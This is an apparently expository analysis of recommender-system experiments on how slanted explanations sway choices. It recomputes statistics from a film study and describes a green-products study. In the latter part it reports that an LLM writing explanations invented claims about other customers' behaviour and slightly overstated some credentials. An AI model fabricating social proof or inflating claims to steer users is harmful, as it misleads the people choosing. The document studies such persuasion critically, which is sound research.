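Each participant gets three tasks of each kind, and across participants every task opens with the good points about half the time. The published patterns don't cover tasks 9 to 12. In those tasks, the slanted film has only good or only bad points, but the two neutral films have both, so a replication needs a rule for which points come first.

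### An imagined free rental

In the free-rental scenario, the participant is travelling alone and can choose from only three films. She must select the one she would prefer to watch "based on the information provided". The instructions don't mention that some of that information may be slanted.

Balog and Radlinski used a similar scenario in 2020, asking crowd workers to recommend a film to a friend who would be on a plane with a limited selection. They wanted a realistic setting that people could easily relate to. In the later version, the participant is travelling alone, so she doesn't need to please anyone else, and the rental is free, so price doesn't affect her decision. The limit of three gives a plausible reason why she can't search for something better. She can't reject all three, so every task produces a pick.

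In the 2023 experiment, each film appears with its title, poster and a synopsis, and any explanation comes below them. The synopsis may also influence what people choose, which could weaken the explanation's effect. When Balog and Radlinski asked people how much a text made them want to watch a film, standard plot descriptions averaged 3.12 on a four-point scale, against 2.86 for texts that crowd workers had written to persuade. With about 30 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, but the persuasive texts showed no advantage over the plot descriptions.

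## What the selection task found

Without explanations, participants picked the predicted favourite in 43% of their choices, the film from B in 31% and the film from C in 26%. Random picks would give each film about 33%, so the ranking reflected participants' tastes, but only weakly.

These shares come from 258 choices, two by each of the 129 participants, so chance could have shifted them by several points. Balog and colleagues give each share a 95% confidence interval of 6 or 7 points on either side. They use the method from Goodman's *On Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multinomial Proportions* (1965), which makes the intervals wide enough that all three would contain the true shares in at least 95% of repeated studies. Each interval is therefore about a fifth wider than one calculated for a single share.

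Goodman also gives a margin for the gap between two shares in the same sample. With three films it is

2.39 × √((*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²) / *n*)

where *p* and *q* are the two shares and *n* is the number of choices. The predicted favourite leads the film from C by 17 points, with a margin of 12, so that lead is very unlikely to be luck. The film from B leads the film from C by only 5 points, with a margin of 11. The algorithms could tell the top of a person's list from the bottom, but the data don't show that they could tell the middle from the bottom.

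When all three films had neutral explanations, the predicted favourite still came first, with 40% of the picks. The film from C got 32% and the film from B got 28%. Balog and colleagues did not expect the film from C to beat the film from B, but they use the neutral shares as the baseline for the slanted tasks.

### Slanting one film out of three

In the table below, a praised film has three or four good points in its explanation, and a criticised film has three or four bad points. The participants made 516 choices with a praised film and 516 with a criticised one. Each group of choices was split at random among the three buckets, so each slanted row covers about 172 choices.

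| Text under the films | Picked A | Picked B | Picked C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| All neutral | 40% | 28% | 32% |
| A praised | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| A criticised | 37% | 34% | 29% |
| B praised | 37% | 42% | 21% |
| B criticised | 41% | 30% | 28% |
| C praised | 36% | 27% | 38% |
| C criticised | 50% | 29% | 21% |

Praise raised a film's share in all three buckets. Criticism lowered it for the films from A and C, but the film from B did slightly better with critical text than with neutral text. The film from C also lost three points when the predicted favourite was criticised, although that should have helped both of the other films. Balog and colleagues leave these anomalies to future work and conclude that slanted explanations have a large effect on what people select.

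Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025) later cited the experiment in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* as showing "a large effect on the item selections", but they didn't give a size or a margin.

Balog and colleagues also publish only the combined shares for mild and strong slants, although the experiment was designed to measure the difference between them. The paper therefore doesn't show whether four good points moved more people than three. That would have been a useful check, because if the slant was causing the changes, a stronger slant should usually have caused bigger ones.

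### The "9%" and the "19%"

Balog and colleagues highlight that criticising the predicted favourite reduced its selection "by 9%", and praising the film from C increased that film's selection by "almost 19%". These are relative changes, not percentage points. The predicted favourite fell 3 points, from 40% to 37%, and the film from C rose 6 points, from 32% to 38%. The 6-point rise is 18.75% of 32, which matches the "almost 19%". The 3-point fall is only 7.5% of 40, so the 9% presumably comes from unrounded shares.

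The distinction matters to readers. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, tested it on visitors to the BBC News website, who read that eating mushrooms lowered the chance of mild cognitive impairment. One version of the story said the chance fell by 50%, and the other said it fell from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. People who read only the relative figure guessed the underlying numbers, and their typical guess at the higher one was off by 11 in 100. People who read the actual numbers typically recalled them exactly. Recalling a number is easier than working one out, but a reader who sees only "19%" in an abstract or a citation has to work out the underlying numbers.

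Balog and colleagues don't publish a test of either change, and they say that they plan a more detailed statistical analysis. The margins from here on are therefore new arithmetic on their rounded shares, and do not come from their paper. For two separate groups of choices, the usual 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

For the criticised favourite, *p*₁ is 0.37 with *n*₁ = 172, and *p*₂ is 0.40 with *n*₂ = 258. The margin comes to 9 points. The same sum for each slanted film, measured against its own share under neutral text, gives:

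| Slanted film | Change in its share | Margin | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A praised | +9 points | ±10 | +22% |
| A criticised | −3 points | ±9 | −8% |
| B praised | +14 points | ±9 | +50% |
| B criticised | +2 points | ±9 | +7% |
| C praised | +6 points | ±9 | +19% |
| C criticised | −11 points | ±8 | −34% |

Both highlighted changes are smaller than their margins of error. The true effect of criticising the favourite could be anywhere from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 6, and that of praising the film from C could be anywhere from a drop of 3 to a rise of 15.

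That does not make the effects zero. Greenland and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list treating it as if it did as a common mistake, because a small study can miss even a large effect. Detecting a fall from 40% to 37% four times out of five would take roughly 4,100 choices in each condition, far more than this study had.

The two highlighted results are extreme in that they pair the best-ranked film with bad publicity and the worst-ranked film with good publicity, but they are not the largest in the table, either. The film from B gained 14 points from praise, and the film from C lost 11 from criticism. Both changes are larger than their margins of error. With six comparisons, though, there is a fair chance that at least one will appear statistically significant by luck. After a standard correction for six tests, the first result remains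 significant and the second falls just short.

Balog and colleagues also point out that the film from C, when praised, reached about the same share as the predicted favourite when criticised (38% and 37%). Those shares come from different tasks, so nobody chose between the two films described that way. A fairer comparison is the row where the film from C has praise and the predicted favourite has neutral text, in which the films got 38% and 36%. That difference is well within chance, so as far as one can tell from this sample, a few good phrases were enough to cancel the advantage of ranking about two buckets higher.

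### Praised films against criticised ones

Looking at each bucket separately leaves little data in each, so this comparison uses all of the slanted choices. Averaged over the three buckets, people picked the film with the slanted text 43% of the time when the text praised it and 29% of the time when the text criticised it, a gap of about 14 points with a margin of 6. This is the strongest result in the experiment. Slanted wording changed what people picked, in the expected direction and by enough to matter to anyone promoting a film.

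The gap is also present in each bucket: 12 points for A, 12 for B and 17 for C.

A second baseline has no sampling error. The computer chose at random which film to slant, so if the text made no difference, people would pick that film one time in three, however popular A, B and C were. Praise raised the slanted film's share about 10 percentage points above one third, with a margin of error of 4 points. Criticism lowered it 4 points below one third, also with a margin of 4, so the effect of criticism is at the edge of what chance could produce. Praise may have had a stronger effect than criticism, but the evidence for that difference is also borderline.

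The published shares are rounded to two decimal places, so a difference between two of them could be off by as much as one percentage point. An error of that size is serious for a drop of 3 points, though trivial for a gap of 14.

The other problem, which also affected the purchase experiment with review summaries, is that the formula treats every choice as independent, although each participant made four choices with a praised film and four with a criticised one. Researchers could fit a model that allows for this if they had the individual records, but the paper gives only totals. A strict alternative is to count each person's four choices of a kind as one observation. This doubles the margin to about 12 points, which is still slightly less than the gap of 14.

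### How often people passed over the predicted favourite

None of this yet answers the question of how often a slant leads people to something other than the predicted favourite. A slant can work against the favourite in two ways, by criticising it or by praising a rival, and it can help the favourite in two ways as well. Subtracting A's share from 100% gives the rate of non-preferred picks in each case:

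| Text under the films | Effect expected on the favourite | Non-preferred picks |
|---|---|---|
| All neutral | None | 60% |
| A criticised | Hurts | 63% |
| B praised | Hurts | 63% |
| C praised | Hurts | 64% |
| A praised | Helps | 51% |
| B criticised | Helps | 59% |
| C criticised | Helps | 50% |

When explanations were slanted against the predicted favourite, non-preferred picks rose from 60% with neutral text to 63% or 64%. Across the three cases combined, the rise was about 3 points with a margin of error of 7 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that a hostile slant produced more non-preferred picks than neutral text did. It may have, and the rise was in the expected direction in all three cases, but they share the same neutral baseline. If that baseline was slightly low by chance, all three cases would show a small rise.

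Slanted explanations changed the rate of non-preferred picks more when they favoured the ranking. When the explanations praised the predicted favourite, non-preferred picks fell 9 points to 51%, a change just within its margin of 10 points.

The effect is clearer when hostile slants are compared directly with helpful ones. Non-preferred picks averaged 63% with hostile slants and 53% with helpful ones, a gap of 10 points with a margin of error of 6. On these figures, an operator who could choose the slant would change about one choice in ten. But under the more conservative treatment of repeated choices, the margin grows to about 12 points, and the gap can no longer be distinguished from zero.

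The hostile slant may have had a small effect because the recommender's favourite had little advantage to lose. If people had ignored the ranking and picked at random, they would have chosen a non-preferred film 67% of the time. With neutral text they did so 60% of the time, so the favourite had an advantage of only 7 points over a random film, and a hostile slant removed about half of it. The results therefore don't establish that people resist being talked out of a good recommendation but are happy to be talked into one. A recommender that predicted people's tastes better would have given its favourite a larger advantage, but this experiment can't settle whether a hostile slant would then have had a larger effect or whether people with a strong favourite would have ignored it.

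### Thumbs and sentences

The average effect conceals a marked contrast between the lists with thumbs and the fluent texts. The table gives the share of choices that went to the slanted film itself:

| Slanted film | List, praised | List, criticised | Fluent, praised | Fluent, criticised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 35% | 49% | 40% |
| B | 45% | 19% | 39% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 19% | 35% | 23% |
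| Average | 44.7% | 24.3% | 41.0% | 34.3% |

The gap between praise and criticism is about 20 points in the list format and about 7 points in the fluent format, each with a margin of 8. Most of the difference comes from criticism, which hardly put people off when it was written in sentences. Praise worked nearly as well in sentences as it did with thumbs.

Two cells in the fluent half of the table do not fit the pattern. The predicted favourite kept its neutral share of 40% when the sentences criticised it, and the film from B rose from 28% to 40% when it was criticised. Each cell covers only about 86 choices, and the 12-point rise has a margin of error of 13 points, so it may be due to chance.

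Balog and colleagues suggest that thumbs make the good and bad points explicit, whereas fluent text can hide the difference between them. This is plausible, since thumbs are quicker to count and sentences may soften a complaint.

The two formats do seem to differ when compared directly, as the list gap exceeds the fluent gap by about 14 points, with a margin of 12. The direct comparison is needed because, as Greenland and colleagues stress, a clear effect in one format and an unclear effect in the other may barely differ from each other. But the difference depends heavily on the strange result for B. Without B, it shrinks to 7 points and the margin grows to 14. It is safest to say that the effect of slant is well established for lists with thumbs, while the evidence for sentences is only suggestive.

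Balog and colleagues see more agreement between the formats than this. They compare the direction of change from neutral text in 18 cells (three films in each of six slanted conditions) and say that the two formats agree in 14. Their table shows agreement in 13 and opposite directions in 4. In the remaining cell, the criticised favourite's share doesn't change in fluent text. Three of the four disagreements occur when the text criticises the film from B. These three are linked because the shares in a set add up to 100%, so if one film gains 12 points, the others must lose 12 between them.

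For the same reason, 13 or 14 agreements out of 18 is weaker support than it seems. Both formats also start from the same neutral shares to two decimals (40%, 28% and 32%). With 129 choices in each format, differences of several points would be normal even if the format had no effect. The match could be a coincidence, or the table may repeat the combined shares in both halves.

The experiment compared lists with sentences but did not compare two phrasings of the same sentence, so it did not test the effect of wording itself. Balog and colleagues say that the phrasing of the fluent texts might play a role, and propose measuring it in future. Maes and colleagues cite the paper for the stronger claim that subtle changes in wording can significantly affect persuasiveness.

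### Why the film from C did well under neutral text

The swap between B and C is small, but it matters because the neutral shares are the baseline for every change that Balog and colleagues report. They consider two possible reasons for it. The recommender may not separate middling films from low-ranked ones very well, which would make the order partly noise. Or seeing good and bad points side by side may encourage people to take a risk on a film they would otherwise have skipped. Balog and colleagues think noise is less likely, because the films' shares fell in the expected order when there were no explanations, and 258 choices is a fairly large sample.

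Neither reason is very strong. The expected order without explanations put B 5 points ahead of C, a lead well within chance. With neutral text, C led by 4 points. That 9-point swing has a margin of error of 13 points, so two samples of 258 could easily differ this much if the explanations had no effect on the order of B and C.

In the slanted tasks where the slant fell on the predicted favourite, the films from B and C both had neutral text, as in the baseline. If neutral text drew people toward riskier films, the film from C should have stayed ahead in those tasks. Across roughly 344 such choices, the film from B averaged 29.5% and the film from C 27.5%. This lead is too small to prove that B was more popular, but the film from C did not come out ahead again. Noise looks like the better explanation, and the 32% for C was probably a little high by chance.

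This would explain one of the anomalies. A rival should gain when the text criticises the predicted favourite, but the film from C appeared to lose three points, measured against a normal share of 32%. If its normal share was nearer 28%, it gained slightly.

It also changes how to interpret the "almost 19%". Praise added 12 points, with a margin of 9, to the 26% that the film from C got with no explanations, and criticism took away only 5. These figures mix the effect of the slant with the effect of adding any text, so they can't replace the published ones, but they show that the size of the headline result depends on the choice of baseline. The 14-point gap between praised and criticised films doesn't depend on that choice, because it doesn't use the neutral tasks.

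## What a shift in selections can and cannot prove

The 14-point gap between praised and criticised films is good evidence that the text changed what people picked. It doesn't show whether the people who switched ended up with a film they liked less, or whether they would have switched for a real rental.

### Weak predictions or fickle people

Without explanations, participants picked the predicted favourite 43% of the time, against 33% for random picking. One possible reason the rate was not higher is that the software predicts badly. Every participant might have one film in each set that she would pick on any day, with the software ranking that film first in only 43 sets out of 100. Another possibility is that the software predicts well but people's choices vary from day to day. It might always identify the film that a participant likes most on average, while she picks that film on only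 43 days out of 100 because her choice depends on her mood.

Both accounts produce the same shares, so more data of the same kind can't decide between them. Showing people the same three films twice can:

| | Steady people, weak predictions | Fickle people, good predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Picks of A, B and C | 43%, 31%, 26% | 43%, 31%, 26% |
| Same pick when the set comes up again | 100% | 35% |

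The 35% is the chance that two independent picks match, which is 0.43² + 0.31² + 0.26². A real experiment would probably give a figure in between. The researcher would also need to hide the repeats among other sets, because a participant who remembers her first answer may give it again to be consistent. Balog and colleagues never show anyone the same film twice, so their data can't answer this question.

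In other experiments, too, people often choose differently in apparently identical situations, even a very short time apart. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) cite several such studies in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. They write about choices between lotteries, where the share of people choosing each lottery can vary because people differ or because one person changes her mind. They argue that testing a theory of preferences against these shares requires a model of the randomness.

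Whether a slanted explanation helped or hurt depends on how good the predictions are and how consistently people choose. Praise for the predicted favourite cut non-preferred picks by 9 percentage points. If the predictions are good and people choose inconsistently, nine travellers in 100 got a film they like more. If the predictions are weak and people choose consistently, those nine gave up the film they would have picked on any other day for one that the software wrongly ranked first. The praise would then have hurt them, unless it told them something useful about the film.

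Economists have run into a similar problem with risk. People choose a safe bet over a risky one more often than the prices they put on the two bets would imply, and some researchers concluded that people have no stable preferences. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that two noisy measures of the same stable preference need not agree. Even under the paper's strictest assumptions, the shares of people favoring each bet were statistically distinguishable from what stable preferences allow in only about 20% of 323 earlier experiments. But when the researchers used data that linked each person's choices to their own valuations, and also assumed that tastes and noise are normally distributed, they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groups of data.

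The ratings in Stage 1 of the film experiment and the picks in Stage 2 are also two noisy measures of taste, so they can disagree even if people's tastes don't change. To find out why they disagree, a researcher should compare each person's ratings with that person's repeated picks, because totals are of little help.

Response times offer another way to handle noise. *Recovering Preferences when Choices Are Noisy* (2018) proves that if the response times for a pair of options meet a certain condition, the choices reveal which option a person prefers, whatever form the noise takes. The intuition is that people decide quickly when one option suits them much better. This method would be hard to use in the film task because participants spent much of their average 43 seconds per choice reading.

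### Close choices move most

The effect of a slant also depends on how close the choice was beforehand. Economists often describe this with the logit model, which gives every item a score *V* for its appeal and turns the scores into probabilities. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the formula for a set of *J* items:

*P*(*i*) = exp(*V*ᵢ) / (exp(*V*₁) + … + exp(*V*ⱼ))

The odds of picking an item are *P*/(1 − *P*), and the logarithm of the odds is the log-odds. If a slant adds 0.6 to an item's score, it adds 0.6 to the log-odds and multiplies the odds by exp(0.6), or about 1.82. The same push has very different effects on the item's share:

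| Share before | Odds before | Odds after | Share after | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 4% | +2 | +79% |
| 12% | 0.14 | 0.25 | 20% | +8 | +66% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.82 | 65% | +15 | +29% |
| 90% | 9.00 | 16.40 | 94% | +4 | +5% |

The push adds the most percentage points to the item at 50%, but it produces the largest relative increase for the least popular item. Balog and colleagues compare relative changes of 9% and 19%, so their comparison can't show which film's selection rate was easier to change.

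Praise may have had the same effect on all three films when measured in log-odds. Adding 0.4 to the log-odds of each neutral share predicts shares of 50%, 37% and 41% for the praised films from A, B and C. The actual shares were 49%, 42% and 38%, which is as close as one could expect from samples of this size.

An option can have a 50% share even if nobody found the choice close. If every traveller has a 50% chance of picking the ghost story, a push of 0.6 raises its share from 50% to 65%. But suppose half of the travellers pick it 95% of the time and the other half pick it 5% of the time. Its share is still 50%, but the same push raises it only to 53%. A small shift can therefore mean that the text was weak or that people already had strong preferences.

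Researchers can't tell strong tastes from low noise in a multinomial logit model by looking at choices alone. In the Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture slides, *Multinomial logit*, every item gets the same share when noise is unlimited, and the best item is always chosen when there is no noise. The slides warn that the noise still has a scale, even though the model can't identify it.

The logit model also assumes that a slanted item takes picks from its rivals in proportion to their shares. If two of the three films were ghost stories, praise for one would probably take more picks from the other than from the courtroom drama. Experimenters can make the test more sensitive by matching the options in advance, as Halimeh and colleagues did with coffees and hotels, so that more of the choices are close.

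### The share of people who could still be persuaded

If 80 people in 100 already choose a product, an advertisement can win over at most 20. The *persuasion rate* allows for this by counting only the people who were not already going to choose it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, use it to compare studies of advertising, elections, charity appeals and financial news. When everyone in the treated group sees the message and nobody in the control group does, the formula is

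persuasion rate = (treated share − control share) / (1 − control share)

In one of their examples, from 1926, a reminder card raised voter registration from 33% to 42%. Dividing the 9-point rise by the 67% who would not have registered without the card gives a rate of 13.4%.

If only some of the treated group see the message, researchers must also divide the rate by the difference in exposure between the groups. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by only one percentage point. If turnout was already 80% and only one voter in ten received the mailing, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

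For the film experiment, the neutral tasks serve as the control group. Praise aims to make people pick the film, and criticism aims to make them pick something else, so the table counts a different outcome for each:

| Slanted film | Outcome counted | Share with neutral text | Share with slanted text | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A praised | Picks A | 40% | 49% | 15% |
| B praised | Picks B | 28% | 42% | 19% |
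| C praised | Picks C | 32% | 38% | 9% |
| A criticised | Picks B or C | 60% | 63% | 8% |
| B criticised | Picks A or C | 72% | 70% | −7% |
| C criticised | Picks A or B | 68% | 79% | 34% |

Balog and colleagues highlight two results, criticism of A and praise for C, that differ greatly in relative change but have nearly the same persuasion rate.

If we pool the three films and use one third as the control share, praise persuaded about 15% of the people it could have persuaded, with a margin of error of 6 points. Criticism persuaded 12%, with a margin of 12 points. Praise seemed more than twice as strong as criticism in percentage points, but much of that difference arises because twice as many people could be won over as put off. Praise is also about twice as strong on the log-odds scale. A claim that praise works better than criticism therefore depends on the measure as well as the data.

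Jun and Lee (2018) show in *Identifying the effect of persuasion* that the formula gives the true share of people persuaded only if the message never pushes anyone the wrong way. A reader who distrusts four compliments in a row might avoid a film she would otherwise have picked. If praise wins over 13 people in 100 and puts off 3, the formula gives only the net gain of 10. Jun and Lee also show that when some people in the treated group never take in the message, the formula gives a lower limit on the share the message could persuade. All the film participants had the text in front of them, but some may not have read it.

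The formula also cannot identify who was persuaded. Of every 100 people shown a set with one praised film, 43 picked that film. About 33 of them would have picked it without the praise, but nobody can tell which ones.

Incomplete exposure can leave the average persuasion rate almost unknown. Jun and Lee reanalysed data on Fox News and voting, in which many people who could receive the channel didn't watch it. They found that the average persuasion rate in the whole population could have been anything from 1% to 99%. The definition is also worth checking, because Salvi and colleagues use "persuasion rate" to mean simply the share of participants who chose a promoted book.

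### Influence and information

DellaVigna and Gentzkow deliberately count both informative and uninformative messages as persuasion. They distinguish belief-based theories, in which people act on what they learn about the product, from preference-based theories, in which the message changes what people do without giving them relevant information. A South African lender's mailing is a good example of the second effect. Changing the picture on the letter had a large effect on how many people took out a loan, though the picture gave no information about the loan's terms.

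Slanted film texts could change a traveller's pick by informing her or just by looking positive. All the good points came from real reviews, so reading that the ghost story has a "superb lead" may tell her something that matters to her. Or she may only notice four thumbs pointing up. She would pick the same film in both cases, so her pick alone can't show which one happened.

One way to separate the two is to give another group the film's four good points and its four bad ones. If as many people pick the ghost story after reading all eight as after reading only the good ones, leaving out the bad ones made little difference. If far fewer do, the slant worked by withholding information people would have used. Halimeh and colleagues separate content from wording with a version that states the same facts plainly.

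Even that comparison doesn't show harm unless people also rate the film they picked after watching it. The researcher must then compare the ratings from everyone who saw a slanted set with those from everyone who saw a neutral one. Comparing only the people who picked the ghost story would mislead, because those who pick it without any praise probably like ghost stories more than those who need persuading.

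This makes harm hard to detect. Suppose that a slant changes what ten viewers in 100 pick, and that each of those ten rates the evening two points lower on a scale from 1 to 7. The group's average rating falls by only 0.2 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting that fall four times out of five would take about 880 viewers in each group.

Asking people how satisfied they are right after choosing is much easier but less informative. Halimeh and colleagues found no loss of satisfaction when explanations steered people toward greener products, but the participants had not drunk the coffee or slept in the hotel they chose.

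An offer to swap is more revealing. After the traveller picks the ghost story, the service could show her the book's four bad points and let her change her mind. A control group that chose from neutral texts would need the same offer, because some people will swap regardless of what they picked first. Salvi and colleagues revealed the promotion just before letting participants reconsider whether to keep their book or take cash, so a change of mind could reflect annoyance at the steering as well as doubts about the book. Showing the missing points without mentioning the slant would avoid this problem.

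### Imagined rentals

Nobody in the film experiment received a film. People may choose more carelessly when they won't get what they pick, and careless readers might either skip the explanations or rely on them too heavily.

*Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies that compared imagined choices with real or more realistic ones. In consumer research, 11 of 18 studies found strong evidence that the two differed, but in health research, 7 of 10 found little or no difference.

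In consumer studies, the usual error is that people overstate how often they would buy. In a study of beef steaks, people making imagined choices overstated how often they would buy a steak, but showed no significant error in how much more they would pay for a better one. This is mildly reassuring for the film experiment, which asks only which film people prefer. In another pair of experiments, people overstated what they would pay toward a wildlife campaign but not for an ordinary voucher, perhaps because they could be generous without spending real money. Studies of greener coffee and hotels are therefore more exposed to this problem than studies of films.

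A food experiment in the same review comes closer to the question of slant. Information about taste had more effect when people had to buy and eat the food, while information about health risks had more effect when the choice was imaginary. Real stakes can therefore make a text more or less influential depending on its subject, so we can't simply scale down the film results to account for them.

Market researchers have compared real choices with imagined ones using conjoint analysis, a method that infers the value of each product feature from people's choices among product descriptions. In *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis*, Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005) ran an experiment at dinnertime in a Chinese restaurant. When participants were held to their choices, those choices correctly predicted later ones 59% of the time, against 26% for imagined choices, on a measure that used the top two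 choices. In a second study, with snacks, the figures were 36% and 16%. Participants who were held to their choices were also more sensitive to price.

Later research suggests a smaller benefit. *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis* (Schramm, 2025) combined the results of many such studies, and OVGU's *A new meta-analysis published in Marketing Letters* reports that real stakes improved prediction accuracy by 12% across 12,980 participants. That gain is worthwhile, but its size suggests that imagined choices are still quite informative. The 12% figure also measures how well one choice predicts another, not how strongly a slant affects choices.

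Giving participants a real stake in their choices costs little when the products are films. The researcher could tell them at the start that the computer will draw one of their 12 choices at random and send them that film, so any choice might be the one that counts. When a researcher can supply only some of the products, *A simple mechanism to incentive-align conjoint experiments* proposes using each person's choices to infer how they would rank the available products, then using that ranking to decide their reward. To find out whether stakes change the effect of a slant, the researcher would offer half of the participants a real film and the other half an imaginary one, then compare how much praise and criticism change the selections in each group.

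Paying people more wouldn't have the same effect. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with AI help. Of the 88 that described the components of pay, 41 mentioned only a fixed payment. Balog and colleagues also paid a standard wage. A bonus can reward correct answers, but a question of taste has no correct answer, so the film itself has to be the incentive.

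Researchers who can't offer real rewards can warn people that imagined choices tend to differ from real ones, ask them to swear to answer honestly, or remind them that they may decline. In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues find that such methods generally reduce this difference, though not in every study.

### No way to decline

The free-rental task has no "none of these" option. A traveller who doesn't want to watch a film still has to choose one, and her pick counts as much as an enthusiast's. By the logit argument, people who barely care which film they get are the easiest to sway, so a forced choice may exaggerate the effect of a slant.

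A forced choice also makes it harder to tell where the extra picks come from. Suppose that, when people may decline, praise raises the ghost story's share from 16% to 22%, while the share who decline falls from 50% to 46% and the other two films lose one point each. Four of the six points gained then come from people who would otherwise have watched nothing, and the predicted favourite loses only one. Without the option to decline, all of the gain would have to come from the other two films.

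People can choose differently when the stakes are imagined, even if they are allowed to decline or keep what they have. Haghani and colleagues found a strong difference between imagined and real choices in 11 consumer studies, 8 of which gave people that option. In a study of donations after wildfires, people agreed to pay three times as often when the payment was imaginary as when it was real.

A two-step question works better. The participant first picks one of the three films, which keeps the results comparable with the 2023 experiment, and then says whether she would take that film or a small sum of money. If she actually receives what she chooses, the second answer separates people who want the film from people who only dislike it less than the other two.

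### Guessing what the study is about

A participant who notices that one film often has a different mix of points may pick the praised film to be helpful, or avoid it to show that she can't be fooled. Researchers call such reactions *demand effects*. The instruction to choose "based on the information provided" may add to them, because someone who would normally ignore reviews and go by the poster might feel obliged to use the text.

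Balog and colleagues did not test for demand effects. The nearest evidence comes from Salvi and colleagues, who asked people after they chose a book whether they had noticed any steering. Fewer than one in four had, even when the assistant was covertly trying to persuade them. But each participant made only one choice. Someone who sees eight slanted sets, four of them with thumbs, has far more chance to notice the steering.

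If guessing drives the results, the effect should change as people see more slanted sets. When tasks are randomly ordered, a researcher can check this by comparing early tasks with late ones. The cleanest comparison uses only the first slanted set each person sees, but with 129 participants its margin of error would be about 16 points, larger than the 14-point gap. A new experiment that showed each person a single slanted set would need roughly 360 people to detect a 14-point gap four times out of five.

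The researcher can also test whether participants choose films to please her by telling one group that she expects people to pick the praised film and another that she expects them to avoid it. If the two groups make nearly the same choices, wanting to please her can't explain much of the effect.

### Longer or more noticeable text

The film experiment's rule of four points per explanation is only a rough control for length, because a point can have one word or five. In one of the paper's examples, "funny, silly, sweet" counts as a single good point although it contains three compliments. If good points tend to be longer than bad ones, explanations with more good points will also be longer. Matching the explanations by word count would remove that difference.

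A slanted text may also attract attention because it differs from the other two, in which case both praise and criticism would help the film. Averaged over praise and criticism, people picked the slanted film 36% of the time. That is about 3 points above the one third expected if standing out made no difference and the two slants cancelled out, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Attention may account for this excess, or praise may have been stronger than criticism. Attention can't explain the 14-point gap between praised and criticised films, because both stand out equally.

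## Experiments that vary the explanation and hold the options comparable

In the film experiment, the effect of a slant depended partly on how well the software had ranked the three films. Researchers can avoid this problem by offering options that suit each person about equally well and changing only the text. If four hotels are equally attractive and two have slanted explanations, about half of the participants should pick one of those two if the slant has no effect. A share well above half means the slant led more people to choose those hotels.

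Halimeh and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 529 people, of whom 262 chose among four instant coffees and 267 among four hotels. Two of the four options in each set had a green credential. Each participant chose only once, so the usual margins of error apply, without the correction for repeated choices that the film experiment needed.

### Finding four hotels that suit the same person

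The coffees came from Amazon's grocery listings, and a coffee counted as greener if its listing made a claim about its packaging, such as that it was recyclable. The hotels came from Vienna's tourism website, and a hotel counted as greener if it held a certificate such as Green Key. The researchers paired each greener item with the most similar item that had no such claim or certificate. This gave them 46 coffees and 97 hotels of each kind, and the two kinds did not differ detectably on any other feature, such as roast level for coffees or saunas for hotels.

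Each participant then picked the features she wanted and ranked them. An item got 1 point for having her top-ranked feature, 0.8 for the second, 0.6 for the third, and so on. If a traveller wanted a pool, Wi-Fi and a restaurant, in that order, a hotel with a pool and Wi-Fi scored 1.8 and one with Wi-Fi and a restaurant scored 1.4.

To make the comparison fair, the software chose four hotels that scored well and matched her on the same top-ranked wishes. Without that match, she might pick a greener hotel just because it had a pool and the ordinary one did not.

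The researchers also hid brand names, prices, customer ratings and the original photographs, any of which could have influenced the choice. Each item first appeared with only a title and its explanation, and participants had to click to see a generic picture and the full details. This made the explanation much more prominent than it would be on an ordinary shopping page.

### Four ways to describe the same hotel

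Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote the explanations while participants were taking part. Each had two sentences and at most 50 words. All of them described how the item matched the participant's wishes, and in three of the four conditions the greener items also got a sentence about their credential:

| Condition | What the text adds for a greener hotel |
|---|---|
| No mention | Nothing about the certificate |
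| Plain mention | "It is also recommended for its Green Key certification" |
| Benefit text | The certificate means that the hotel "actively reduces environmental harm" |
| Popularity text | "Many guests booking in this area have also chosen this hotel" for its certificate |

Because the model wrote the texts live, the researchers checked them afterwards. They used GPT-5.2, which is from a different company, because language models tend to favour their own writing. GPT-5.2 was not told the condition when it sorted the 790 texts that mentioned a credential, and its labels matched the intended type 99.4% of the time. It also classified the green claim as supported by the item's listed credential in all but six texts. Those six slightly overstated the credential, for example by saying that recyclable packaging "will be recycled". Two researchers labelled a sample by hand, and their labels almost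 always matched those from GPT-5.2.

These checks did not cover the claims about other customers. The prompt called for a "concrete behavioral observation" about what similar customers had done, but it supplied only the participant's wishes and the item's features. The model had no sales data, so it had to invent the other customers' behavior. Halimeh and colleagues say that the factual content stayed constant across the three texts, but the popularity text added these invented claims. The benefit text also added information, since a traveller who has never heard of Green Key learns from it what the certificate is for.

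### Mentioning a credential and selling it

| Text on the greener items | People | Picked a greener item | Odds ratio against no mention (95% interval) | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention | 134 | 51% | – | – |
| Plain mention | 131 | 54% | 1.08 (0.66 to 1.77) | 6% |
| Benefit text | 134 | 69% | 2.39 (1.43 to 3.99) | 37% |
| Popularity text | 130 | 67% | 1.89 (1.14 to 3.15) | 33% |

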